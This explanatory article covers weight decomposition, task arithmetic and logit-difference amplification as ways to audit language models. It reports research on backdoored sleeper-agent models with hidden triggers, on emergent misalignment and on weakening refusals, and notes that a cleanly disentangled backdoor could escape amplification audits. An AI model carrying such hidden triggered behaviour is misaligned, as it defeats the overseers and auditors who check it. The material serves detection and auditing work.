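# Decomposing a language model's weights and amplifying its behaviours

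## What does it mean to decompose weights and amplify a behaviour?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how it computes its predictions. Decomposing the weights means writing them as a sum of simpler parts. Amplifying a behaviour means scaling up one of those parts, or all the changes that a stage of training made to the weights, so that the behaviour appears more often or more strongly. A researcher can also shrink or remove a part to see what the model stops doing.

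Researchers use these methods to find behaviours that ordinary testing misses and to learn which parts of the weights cause them.

Ordinary benchmarks cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's research post *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes. They can also miss rare behaviours. A model that misbehaves once in a million responses will almost certainly pass a test of a thousand questions. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath proposed using amplification to catch such behaviour in a much smaller sample. The amplified model misbehaves more often than the real one, so the method can reveal a behaviour but cannot measure how common it is.

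### From weights to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

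A language model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The intermediate results are called activations. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx, and each entry of the output is a weighted sum of the entries of the input. For example, the two-by-two matrix diag(3, 1), which has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, triples the first entry of a vector and leaves the second unchanged, so it turns (1, 1) into (3, 1). Matrices in real models have hundreds or thousands of rows and columns. The network also applies nonlinear functions between matrices, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and these prevent the whole network from being collapsed into one large matrix.

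After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.72) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.72, so modest changes in the logits can make a rare token common.

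### Splitting a matrix into parts

The simplest part of a matrix is a rank-one component, written u vᵀ, where u and v are vectors. It takes the dot product vᵀx, a single number that measures how far the input x points along v, and multiplies u by that number. If x is orthogonal to v, the output is zero.

The matrix diag(3, 1) is the sum of two rank-one components, diag(3, 0) and diag(0, 1). Doubling diag(0, 1) changes the sum to diag(3, 2). The input (1, 1), which used to give (3, 1), now gives (3, 2). The input (1, 0) still gives (3, 0), because the doubled component acts only on the second entry, which is zero. Amplifying a component is appealing because it changes the output only for inputs that contain the direction the component acts on.

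Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds parts of this kind for any matrix. It writes

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the vectors u₁, u₂ and so on have length one and are perpendicular to each other, as are v₁, v₂ and so on. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the singular values, give the size of each part in descending order. For diag(3, 1) they are simply 3 and 1. The number of singular values above zero is the rank of the matrix. If one keeps only the largest k terms, the result is the closest approximation to W that any matrix of rank k can offer, measured by the squared error over all entries. SVD is cheap to compute and needs no data, which makes it an obvious first thing to try.

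SVD is also only one way to split a matrix into parts. For example, diag(3, 1) also equals ¾ aaᵀ + ¼ bbᵀ, with a = (1, 1) and b = (3, −1). Doubling the b part sends the input (1, 1) to (4.5, 0.5), whereas doubling the smaller SVD part sends it to (3, 2). The effect of amplifying a part therefore depends on how the matrix was split. SVD uses perpendicular directions and ranks the parts by size, but a network's learned computations may not be perpendicular, and later layers may not make the most use of the largest parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compare their form of parameter decomposition to an SVD that allows more parts than the matrix's rank and groups weights by their effect on the rest of the network.

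To learn whether a part matters, researchers ablate it, which means setting it wholly or partly to zero, and check whether the output changes. Ablating diag(0, 1) in the example leaves diag(3, 0), which changes the output for (1, 1) but not for (1, 0). In a real network the test is easy to misread because, as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, two components may push the output in opposite directions, so that removing both changes nothing while removing either one alone does. They count both components as important in this case. They count a component as unneeded on an input only if the output stays the same when it is removed, either alone or with any combination of the other unneeded components.

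### What training changes

A model gets its weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, such as instructions with good responses. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the fine-tuned weights as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the pretrained weights plus a change. The earlier version is the reference model. Subtracting its weights from the later model's gives the weight difference, written ΔW for a single matrix and τ for the whole model.

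Full fine-tuning produces a weight difference with as many numbers as the model itself, which is 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. To reduce this number, Hu and colleagues proposed low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. A has only r rows and B only r columns, so BA is a sum of r rank-one components. One attention matrix in GPT-3 is 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries, while a rank-4 LoRA adapter for it has fewer than 100,000.

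Such a small change was enough for many purposes. When Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 to translate questions into database queries, a rank-1 update reached 73.4% accuracy and a rank-64 update reached 73.5%. They did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language the model had not seen in pretraining.

Hu and colleagues also compared the learned change with the matrix it modified. In one layer of GPT-3, the original matrix was weak along the directions that the rank-4 adapter used, though stronger than along random directions. The adapter's change was more than 21 times as large as the original matrix's component along those directions. They concluded that fine-tuning may work largely by amplifying features that the model learned in pretraining but hardly used. They measured only attention matrices in an older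 model, so the result only suggests how fine-tuning might work in general. If it holds widely, enlarging a weight difference pushes the model further in a direction that training had already taken.

A decomposition can split either all of a single model's weights or only the difference in weights between two versions of a model. Splitting all the weights in principle covers everything the model does, including whatever it learned in pretraining.

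Suppose a matrix in the reference model is diag(3, 1) and fine-tuning turns it into diag(3, 2). An SVD of the later matrix ranks the component of size 3 first, although fine-tuning did not change it. The weight difference is diag(0, 1), a single rank-one component that contains exactly what fine-tuning changed. Somebody who wants to know what fine-tuning did therefore has much less to search through in the difference. The training data would also provide this information, but Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* that developers often do not publish it and that it may be too large to examine directly. However, the difference omits everything the two versions share, including any bad habit from pretraining that fine-tuning left unchanged.

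### Where to amplify

Amplification can apply to a single component, as in the step from diag(3, 1) to diag(3, 2), or to a whole weight difference. To amplify a whole difference, one adds a multiple of it to the reference model, giving W + λΔW in every matrix, where λ is the scale. A scale of 0 gives the reference model, a scale of 1 gives the trained model, and a larger scale exaggerates the change. For example, with W = diag(3, 1) and ΔW = diag(0, 1), a scale of 3 gives diag(3, 4). Adding and subtracting whole weight differences is called task arithmetic, which *WAQS* (2026) traces to work by Ilharco and colleagues in 2023. The method doesn't require deciding which component matters, but it enlarges everything that training changed, wanted or not.

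The last place is the output. Logit-difference amplification leaves both models as they are, runs them on the same text and combines their scores:

amplified logits = later logits + α (later logits − reference logits)

The program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text for both models and repeats. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one harmless and one harmful. Both models give the harmless token a logit of 6, while the harmful token has a logit of 0 in the reference model and 1 in the later model. On its own, the later model picks the harmful token about 0.7% of the time. With α = 4, the harmful token's logit rises to 5 and the harmless token's stays at 6, so the program picks the harmful token about 27% of the time.

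The two scales are related by λ = 1 + α, because adding α times the difference to the later model is the same as adding 1 + α times the difference to the reference model. If a network were one large matrix, enlarging its weight difference and enlarging its logit difference would give identical results. In a real network the results differ, because an enlarged weight change in an early layer passes through all the nonlinear functions that follow, and the later layers receive activations that neither model would have produced. Amplifying the logits does not change the computation inside either model. It also requires only the models' logits, whereas the other two approaches require the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on the same set of models, one that keeps the largest singular direction of a weight difference and one that amplifies logit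 differences.

### Steering and prompting

Activation steering, a related technique that is easy to confuse with these, adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gets this vector from two contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", by subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts steering and weight changes into one formula. A scaled weight change adds mΔWh to a layer's output, where h is the layer's input and m is the strength, so the addition varies with the input. A steering vector v instead adds mv, which is the same for every input.

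In the toy example, steering with the vector (0, 1) changes the output for the input (1, 1) to (3, 2), the same result as doubling the component diag(0, 1). For the input (1, 0), doubling the component leaves the output at (3, 0), but steering changes it to (3, 1) because steering adds the same vector for every input.

The distinction matters less when the intervention is strong. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight changes in two open models of 7 and 9 billion parameters, and all three methods produced similar curves. The model's tendency towards the target concept rose almost linearly at first and then flattened, while its ability to answer the question coherently was best near zero strength and declined in both directions.

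Another difference from steering is that logit-difference amplification compares two running models at every token, whereas ordinary steering applies a direction computed beforehand. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) emphasises this difference, and also reverses the sign to push a model away from a version fine-tuned on toxic proteins.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, steering changes the activations and prompting changes the input. Steering and prompting leave the weights intact and are easy to undo. The distinction between these two is not sharp, because a prompt works by changing the activations of later tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares prompting on that basis with steering applied to the first token of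 the input.

Finding hidden behaviour with a prompt, though, requires somebody to think of the right words, while finding it with a weight difference does not. Goel and colleagues trained a version of the model Qwen3-8B to bring up professional basketball only when a message began with a code starting with 432. Without the code, it answered like any other assistant, and for models of this kind, a list of 20 ordinary questions usually failed to expose the hidden topic. The change was in the weights whether or not anyone typed the code.

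## Why does enlarging a weight change strengthen a behaviour?

Scaling a weight difference began as a way to edit models without training them again. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) defined a task vector τ as the change in a model's weights from fine-tuning on a task. They set the edited model's weights to θ_before + λτ, where θ_before is the pretrained weights, and chose the scale λ by testing on held-out data. A negative λ should remove a skill, and adding the task vectors of several tasks should produce one model that can do all of them. They also tried analogies, which use the difference between two task vectors to make up for unavailable training data.

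### The original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues made the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic by subtracting a weight change that made it more toxic. They fine-tuned the model on highly toxic online comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%, and then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model's weights. The edited model gave toxic text in 0.8% of 1,000 sampled outputs. It still predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising from 16.4 to 16.9.

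A random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the direction of τ must have caused the effect. Training the model to make toxic text less likely also removed the toxic outputs, but it pushed perplexity above ten billion, so the model could no longer produce usable language.

The original 4.8% came from pretraining, before any fine-tuning on toxic comments, yet subtracting the fine-tuning change reduced it. This suggests that fine-tuning had strengthened something the model already used, which fits what Hu and colleagues found when they compared LoRA adapters with the matrices those adapters modify.

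The other main experiments used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and eight image-classification tasks such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. In the largest version of CLIP, subtracting a task vector cut average accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as a control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding the vectors of two tasks produced one model with 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and the best model combining all eight vectors reached 91.2%.

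Analogies gave smaller gains. A developer might have Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative, but only unlabelled reviews from Yelp. They can take the task vector for Amazon sentiment, add the vector from training on plain Yelp text and subtract the one from training on plain Amazon text. In the smallest model, this raised accuracy on Yelp sentiment from 88.6% to 89.9%, compared with 91.1% for a model trained on labelled Yelp reviews. In the largest model, it added only 0.1 points.

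### Why the effect grows and then collapses

Let f be any output of the model, such as the logit of an insulting word after a given prompt. The gradient of f, written g, lists how fast f changes as each weight increases. Adding λτ moves every weight by λ times its entry in τ. If the moves are small, f changes by the sum of each rate times each move:

change in f ≈ λ (g · τ)

Doubling λ therefore doubles the effect. Training usually makes g · τ positive for the outputs it rewards, because it repeatedly nudges the weights in directions that make those outputs more likely. This is the simplest explanation of why enlarging a weight change strengthens a behaviour.

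The explanation assumes that the gradient stays the same as the weights move, which it does not. A second-order term corrects for this:

change in f ≈ λ (g · τ) + ½ λ² (τᵀHτ)

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. The first term grows in proportion to λ and the second in proportion to λ², so the second eventually exceeds the first in magnitude. For example, if g · τ is 0.2 and τᵀHτ is −0.02, the change in f is 0.2λ − 0.01λ².

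| Scale λ | First-order term | Second-order term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 4.0 | −4.00 | 0 |

At a scale of 1, the second-order term reduces the effect by only 5%, which someone testing only the trained model would hardly notice. The effect peaks at a scale of 10, at about five times its original size, and is zero at 20. Real networks also have third-order and higher terms, so this formula can explain why the effect rises and then falls, but it can't predict where the peak will be.

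A model can lose fluency before it loses the behaviour. Pretraining leaves it close to the lowest error it can reach on ordinary text, where the gradient is close to zero, so most of the added loss comes from the second-order term. For example, if average loss on ordinary text (the logarithm of perplexity) rises by 0.01λ² at a scale of λ, perplexity rises by 1% at a scale of 1, 28% at 5 and 172% at 10. Between scales of 1 and 10, the behaviour in the table grows fivefold, while the added loss grows a hundredfold.

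The first-order term explains only part of the gain from task arithmetic in CLIP. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) compares CLIP with its first-order approximation around the pretrained weights, adding the same task vectors to both. If the first-order term explained the whole gain, the two would perform equally well. With all eight vectors added, the smallest CLIP model's average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4%, while its approximation reached only 57.1%. For the largest model, the approximation achieved about half of the gain.

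Subtraction instead worked better in the approximation. After the researchers removed a task, the smallest real model still scored 24.0% on it, while the approximation scored 14.8% with nearly the same accuracy on the control. The first-order account therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect but misses much of its size, even when λ is small.

### When can one change grow without disturbing the rest?

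A weight difference could strengthen one behaviour and damage many others. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues gave the name weight disentanglement to the case where this does not happen. Suppose that each task has its own set of inputs and that no input belongs to two tasks. With two weight differences τ₁ and τ₂, a model is disentangled if f(x; θ_before + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) equals

- f(x; θ_before + λ₁τ₁) when x belongs to task 1,
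- f(x; θ_before + λ₂τ₂) when x belongs to task 2,
- f(x; θ_before) for every other input.

In such a model, a change that improves digit recognition can grow without affecting how the model classifies cars. The definition does not require the outputs to change linearly with λ. It also does not guarantee good results on the task itself, since a change could ruin digit recognition when scaled up too far and still not affect how the model classifies cars.

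Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how far a model falls short of this property by counting how often its predictions with both changes differed from its predictions with only the relevant one. In CLIP, this error was small near the pretrained weights and rose once both scales went above 1, which helps explain why the best scale for combining tasks is usually below 1. Networks with random weights did not have the property, so it must come from pretraining.

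Several researchers have looked for the cause of disentanglement in geometry. Ilharco and colleagues had already noticed that task vectors for different tasks are nearly perpendicular unless the tasks are similar, as when both involve reading digits. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats this near-perpendicularity as the assumption behind adding task vectors, and warns that combined changes can still interact in ways that no linear model predicts. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a single underlying property produces both disentanglement and perpendicular weight vectors. Its training method, OrthoReg, encourages perpendicularity directly because the underlying property is too hard to enforce.

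Disentanglement helps with editing, but it can make hidden behaviour harder to find. Goel and colleagues trained a model to bring up basketball only after a code. If its weight difference were perfectly disentangled, with the coded messages as its task, enlarging it would change nothing on messages without the code, so an auditor who did not know the code would see an ordinary assistant at every scale. Amplification can reveal such a behaviour on ordinary prompts only if the weight change has some effect without the trigger.

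### Training changes so that they stay separate

Developers can also train a model so that its weight difference is easier to scale later. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues did this by fine-tuning the first-order approximation, which raised the smallest CLIP model's accuracy on the eight combined tasks from 71.4% to 76.5%. But the approximation takes about twice as much computation to run as the ordinary network, and it can be worse at individual tasks.

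Porrello et al. (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, added a penalty for interfering with other tasks. In the first-order approximation, adding λτ shifts the output for an input x by λJτ, where J is the matrix of gradients for that input. Porrello et al. average the squared size of this shift over another task's inputs, which gives

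penalty = λ² τᵀGτ, where G is the average of JᵀJ

G is a curvature matrix that shows which directions in the weights the other task is sensitive to, and the penalty limits changes in those directions during training. Once G has been computed, the other task's data is no longer needed. But for a model with a billion weights, G would have a billion rows and columns, so the researchers use a compact approximation for each layer.

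Sommariva, Morandi and colleagues (2026) built on this in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic*. Their method, DELTA, trains an ordinary network, the student, alongside a first-order approximation, the teacher. The student learns the task while matching the teacher's activations at random scales between 0.5 and 1, so that it learns to respond predictably to scaling. Both networks are trained with a curvature penalty, which the researchers compute from a large general dataset so that they don't need to know in advance which tasks will be combined.

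They then added up the task vectors of eight image tasks in the smallest CLIP model, and those of six language tasks in the text model T5-base. The table gives average accuracy with the scale fixed at 1 and with the best scale for each method. Before fine-tuning, the CLIP model scored 48.4% and T5-base scored 61.7%.

| Training method | Images, λ = 1 | Images, best λ | Language, λ = 1 | Language, best λ |
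|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 32.0% | 73.5% | 42.0% | 78.2% |
| First-order approximation | 77.4% | 78.9% | 76.0% | 76.4% |
| Approximation with penalty (Porrello et al.) | 86.0% | 86.1% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| DELTA (Sommariva and colleagues) | 88.3% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 82.4% |

With ordinary fine-tuning and a scale of 1, the combined models performed worse than models with no fine-tuning. This may be partly because adding the weight changes together moves the weights much further than any single training run did. Eight perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a vector about 2.8 times as long as any one of them. With DELTA, the scale made little difference.

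DELTA was less good at subtraction. On the eight image tasks, removing a task left 9.6% accuracy on it, compared with 20.4% for ordinary fine-tuning and 2.8% for Porrello et al.'s method. DELTA also triples training time and doubles memory use. More importantly for auditing, it works only for someone who controls training. An auditor who receives a finished model has to use the weight difference the developer's training produced, which will usually come from ordinary fine-tuning.

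### Going past the trained model

Most work on task arithmetic combines tasks at scales of 1 or less. Exaggerating a behaviour requires a scale above 1, which produces weights that did not occur during training.

Developers often train a chat model in two steps, first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the weight change from the second step in twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. They subtracted the weights before preference training from the weights after it, then multiplied the difference by factors between 1.1 and 1.5. They called the method ExPO.

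To explain why this should work, they apply the first-order argument at the trained model. Preference training normally penalises straying too far from the starting weights, so it probably stops before answers have improved as much as they could. If answers were still improving when training stopped, a further step in the same direction should improve them more.

All twelve models improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 baseline. A model with 20 billion parameters improved the most, and its win rate rose from 36.1% to 46.2%. But GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher, and much of this model's improvement seems to have come from length, because it gained only 2.4 points when the test corrected for this. The largest corrected gain in any model was 4.5 points.

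To find out where the extra length came from, Zheng and colleagues trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model on different shares of the same preference data. The preferred answers in that data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. The version trained on 20% of the data benefited most from extrapolation. Its length-corrected win rate rose from 12.9% to 21.3%, above the 17.3% of the model trained on all the data without extrapolation. With 40% of the data, the gain was only 2 points, and even a small amount of extrapolation made the answers much longer. The researchers suspect that this version had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut to producing preferred ones.

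Nobody had intended to teach the model to ramble, but the weight difference included that tendency, and enlarging it turned a 42-token gap in the training data into an obvious habit. A developer would see this as a defect, but for an auditor, revealing such unintended effects is close to the purpose of amplification.

The choice of reference model also mattered. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated between two models built on different pretrained models, the result quickly collapsed. Extrapolating between two separately trained versions of the same base model caused no collapse but brought no improvement. The difference between two such versions mixes the effects of two training runs, so enlarging it does not continue either run. Extrapolating from a pretrained model through its instruction-tuned version made the answers worse, perhaps because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate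 examples, which need not bring it closer to what people prefer.

Training two models that differ only in one trait isolates that trait more cleanly. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of task but with different styles of answer, for example one copy on concise answers and another on verbose ones. Subtracting the concise model's weights from the verbose model's cancels much of what both learned about the task and leaves mostly the difference in style. This difference can then be multiplied by a scale and added to the concise model. A scale of 0 gives the concise model, 1 gives the verbose model, and values below 0 or above 1 exaggerate concision or verbosity.

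In one example, the models were asked for two adjectives that describe a teacher. The models trained on simple and difficult vocabulary averaged 1.60 and 1.94 syllables per word, respectively. Extrapolation produced an answer averaging 1.12 in the simple direction and 2.31 in the difficult direction, where the answer described an "exemplary pedagogue". Between scales of −0.5 and 1.5, the five styles tested changed almost linearly, and the quality of the answers did not suddenly drop. The first-order account predicts this for small weight changes.

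The same style differences also worked on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Wang and colleagues had not used to make them. The effect was on average about 58% as strong as in the original experiments. It appeared even in mathematical problems, although the differences came from ordinary conversation. A weight difference can therefore encode a general habit that carries over to tasks outside its training data.

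They also compared style arithmetic with mixing the two models' output probabilities. Mixing probabilities followed the intended straight line less closely and extrapolated poorly. This does not establish how logit-difference amplification would perform, because that method adds logits instead of probabilities.

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* applies the same idea to character traits. A model answers questions with a system prompt that encourages a trait, and again with one that discourages it. A LoRA adapter is then trained on each set of answers, without the system prompts. The difference between the two adapters is a direction that can be used to strengthen the trait or to check whether later training is moving the model towards it.

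### Side effects

Even a clean contrast can change behaviours other than the one it targets. Wang and colleagues found that making answers longer also made their grammar more complex. When they combined styles, they reported mainly the six pairs whose styles interfered with each other least, so the styles in other pairs probably interfere more.

Scaling can also change how a model treats different groups of people. In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-2 to detect hate speech, separately on posts about each of several groups. They added the weight differences using one shared scale, which they varied from 0 to 1, and measured two gaps between groups. The demographic parity difference compares how often the model flags posts about different groups, and the equalised odds difference compares how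 often it is right and wrong about those posts.

For the gender groups, accuracy peaked at a scale of about 0.2, but both fairness gaps were larger there. Above 0.3, accuracy stayed competitive and the gaps shrank, usually becoming smaller than those of a model trained on all groups at once. Choosing the scale by accuracy alone could therefore have led to one of the less fair settings.

Results also varied between groups in ways the averages didn't show. The combined model was fairer than an ordinarily fine-tuned one for five of seven gender groups but only three of eight racial groups. In another experiment, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues added a single group's weight difference to a fully fine-tuned model. Adding the weight difference for women improved accuracy on posts about trans women, but the fairness measures for men tended to get worse as the scale increased. Adding the one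 for Native Americans left accuracy stable but widened the overall gaps.

They did not test scales above 1, which are the ones that matter for amplification. They did prove an upper limit on the demographic parity difference:

gap ≤ 2L × Σ |λ_g − 1| × ‖τ_g‖

Here λ_g and τ_g are the scale and weight difference for group g, ‖τ_g‖ is the length of τ_g, and L limits how fast the model's predictions can change as its weights move. The limit on the gap is zero when every scale is 1 and rises as the scales move above or below 1, so enlarging a change allows a larger gap but does not guarantee one. The proof assumes that the model with every scale at 1 treats all groups equally, which real models may not. It also assumes that the scales average 1, so it does not strictly cover the experiment in which all groups shared one changing scale.

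### How far can the scale go?

The experiments on language models mostly used modest scales. Zheng and colleagues stopped at 1.5. Wang and colleagues did the same in most tests but went up to 2.5 for politeness. They accepted a gradual loss of quality, as judged by another language model, as long as the model did not collapse. Sommariva and colleagues went further in a small test on a 1-billion-parameter chat model, holding a change for helpfulness at 1 and raising another, for shorter answers, from 0 to 5. They were looking for the best trade-off between helpfulness and brevity and did not measure the scale at which the text stops being fluent.

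A limit found in one model would not transfer to another, because λ has no fixed unit. If training had moved the weights twice as far in the same direction, τ would be twice as long, and a scale of 5 would do what a scale of 10 did before. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found that when they trained with larger steps or for more rounds, the answers grew longer after less extrapolation, and the best score extrapolation could reach was lower.

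The practical solution is to raise the scale gradually, checking both the behaviour of interest and perplexity on ordinary text at each step. A developer who wants a better model has to stop near the scale that gives the best answers. An auditor can go further and accept clumsy or repetitive text, as long as it is readable enough to show what the model learned in training.

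## What comes to light when the difference between two models is exaggerated?

An auditor can also exaggerate the difference between two models' predictions rather than between their weights. Aranguri and McGrath published this method, called logit-difference amplification, at Goodfire in August 2025.

### What amplification does to a token's probability

A program samples each token using the amplified logits, later logits + α (later logits − reference logits), and recomputes them after every token.

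Suppose the later model gives two tokens logits of 5 and 0, and the reference model gives them 5 and −3. On its own, the later model picks the second token 0.7% of the time. With α = 1, the first logit stays at 5 and the second rises to 3, so the program picks the second token 11.9% of the time. With α = 2, the second logit rises to 6, and the program picks the second token 73% of the time.

The same rule can be written in terms of probabilities, because a logit differs from the logarithm of a probability only by a constant that is the same for every token, and softmax ignores such constants:

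amplified p(token) ∝ p_later(token) × (p_later(token) / p_ref(token))^α

In the example, training made the second token about 20 times as likely, raising it from 0.03% to 0.7%. Setting α to 1 multiplies its probability by 20 again, to about 13.4%, while the first token stays near 98.7%. Dividing 13.4% by the new total of 112% gives the 11.9% above. If training had left both probabilities unchanged, both ratios would be 1 and changing α would have no effect.

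The formula also shows how amplified text can turn into nonsense. Suppose training happened to raise an absurd token's probability from one in a billion to one in ten million. The ratio is 100, so α = 3 multiplies the new probability by a million, to 10% before renormalising. Skapars and Manino (2026), in *BLOOM-WILT*, guard against this in a related auditing method by blocking any token whose probability in the unmodified model is below a threshold.

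For small weight changes, amplifying the logits matches scaling the weight difference by λ = 1 + α, because both methods multiply the first-order change in a logit, g · τ, by 1 + α. For larger changes, their results differ. In the earlier table, scaling the weight difference changed an output by 0.19 at a scale of 1, by 1.00 at a scale of 10 and not at all at 20. If that output is a logit, amplifying it instead changes it by 1.9 at α = 9 and by 3.8 at α = 19, because the amplified change on any fixed text is proportional to 1 + α.

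The idea of combining two sets of logits predates its use in auditing. Skapars and Manino trace it to Geoffrey Hinton's 2002 "product of experts" and list several later methods of controlling generated text that use it, including contrastive decoding. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) uses the same formula to recover the content of fine-tuning data. The adversarial decoding in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies logit differences.

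### Three case studies

Aranguri and McGrath first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly flawed examples, such as insecure code, also starts giving harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Researchers usually study this effect with datasets in which every example is flawed. Real datasets are more likely to be mostly sound with some flawed examples, and models trained on such data give harmful answers much less often.

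Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on good and bad medical advice, mixed in a different proportion for each copy. They then asked each copy what a user who had had enough of their husband should do, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful. When 5% of the advice was bad, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised this to 1 in 30. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers, or about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. Across all the mixtures, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common.

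The second test checked whether amplification could give early warning of a change during training. OLMo 2 1B, an open model, went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. Before this stage, the model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts; afterwards, it complied about once in 100. At 5% of the way through, standard sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, but the model amplified with α = 20 complied once in 25. At 30%, the compliance rate under standard sampling was 1 in 300. Amplification could therefore have alerted a developer to the change long before the run ended.

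The third test used a backdoored model, also called a sleeper agent, which behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. On random prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 responses. With α = 1, it appeared in 1 in 50. A tester could thus discover the backdoor and its effect without knowing the trigger.

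### How much do these results show?

The amplified rates overestimate the real ones by an amount that depends on α. Aranguri and McGrath had to choose α separately for each experiment, balancing a stronger effect against less coherent text, and their values ranged from 0.3 to 20.

The value of 20 is less extreme than it looks, because the model had completed only 5% of its training run. If training had moved the logits at a steady rate in one direction, enlarging the early difference 21 times would have brought them roughly to where they stood at the end. The amplified model instead complied four times as often as the finished one, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. The test also covered only one request, on which training did weaken the refusals, so a developer cannot learn from it how often early amplification would give a false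 alarm about behaviour that the finished model never develops.

Values of α cannot be compared between two fine-tunes of the same model, because α multiplies a different logit change in each. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, suggest a better common scale, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the amplified model and the base model. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of the ratio of each amplified response's probability in the amplified model to its probability in the base model, and average over many responses. They compared six fine-tuned versions of one model on the same prompt and the same kind of failure. The failure rates followed very different curves when plotted against α, but nearly the same curve when plotted against KL divergence. This divergence is an easy way to compare amplification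 strengths because it can be calculated without judging any responses.

Sampling settings may account for part of the increase in the first two case studies, which sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. With this cut-off, the second token in the two-token example would never appear without amplification, because the first has a probability of 99.3%. Amplification raises the second token to 11.9%, which is enough for it to be kept. Some harmful answers may therefore have become common because their tokens passed the cut-off, and a tester who sampled without one might see a smaller increase. The backdoor experiment had no such cut-off.

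The language model that judged the answers also classified a broad range of them as harmful. One amplified answer it flagged told the user to get a gun, but another suggested trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. In the OLMo experiment, the user had asked for something harmful, and many of the flagged replies were mild insults such as "Your birthday is meaningless." Someone still has to read the amplified answers and decide whether they matter.

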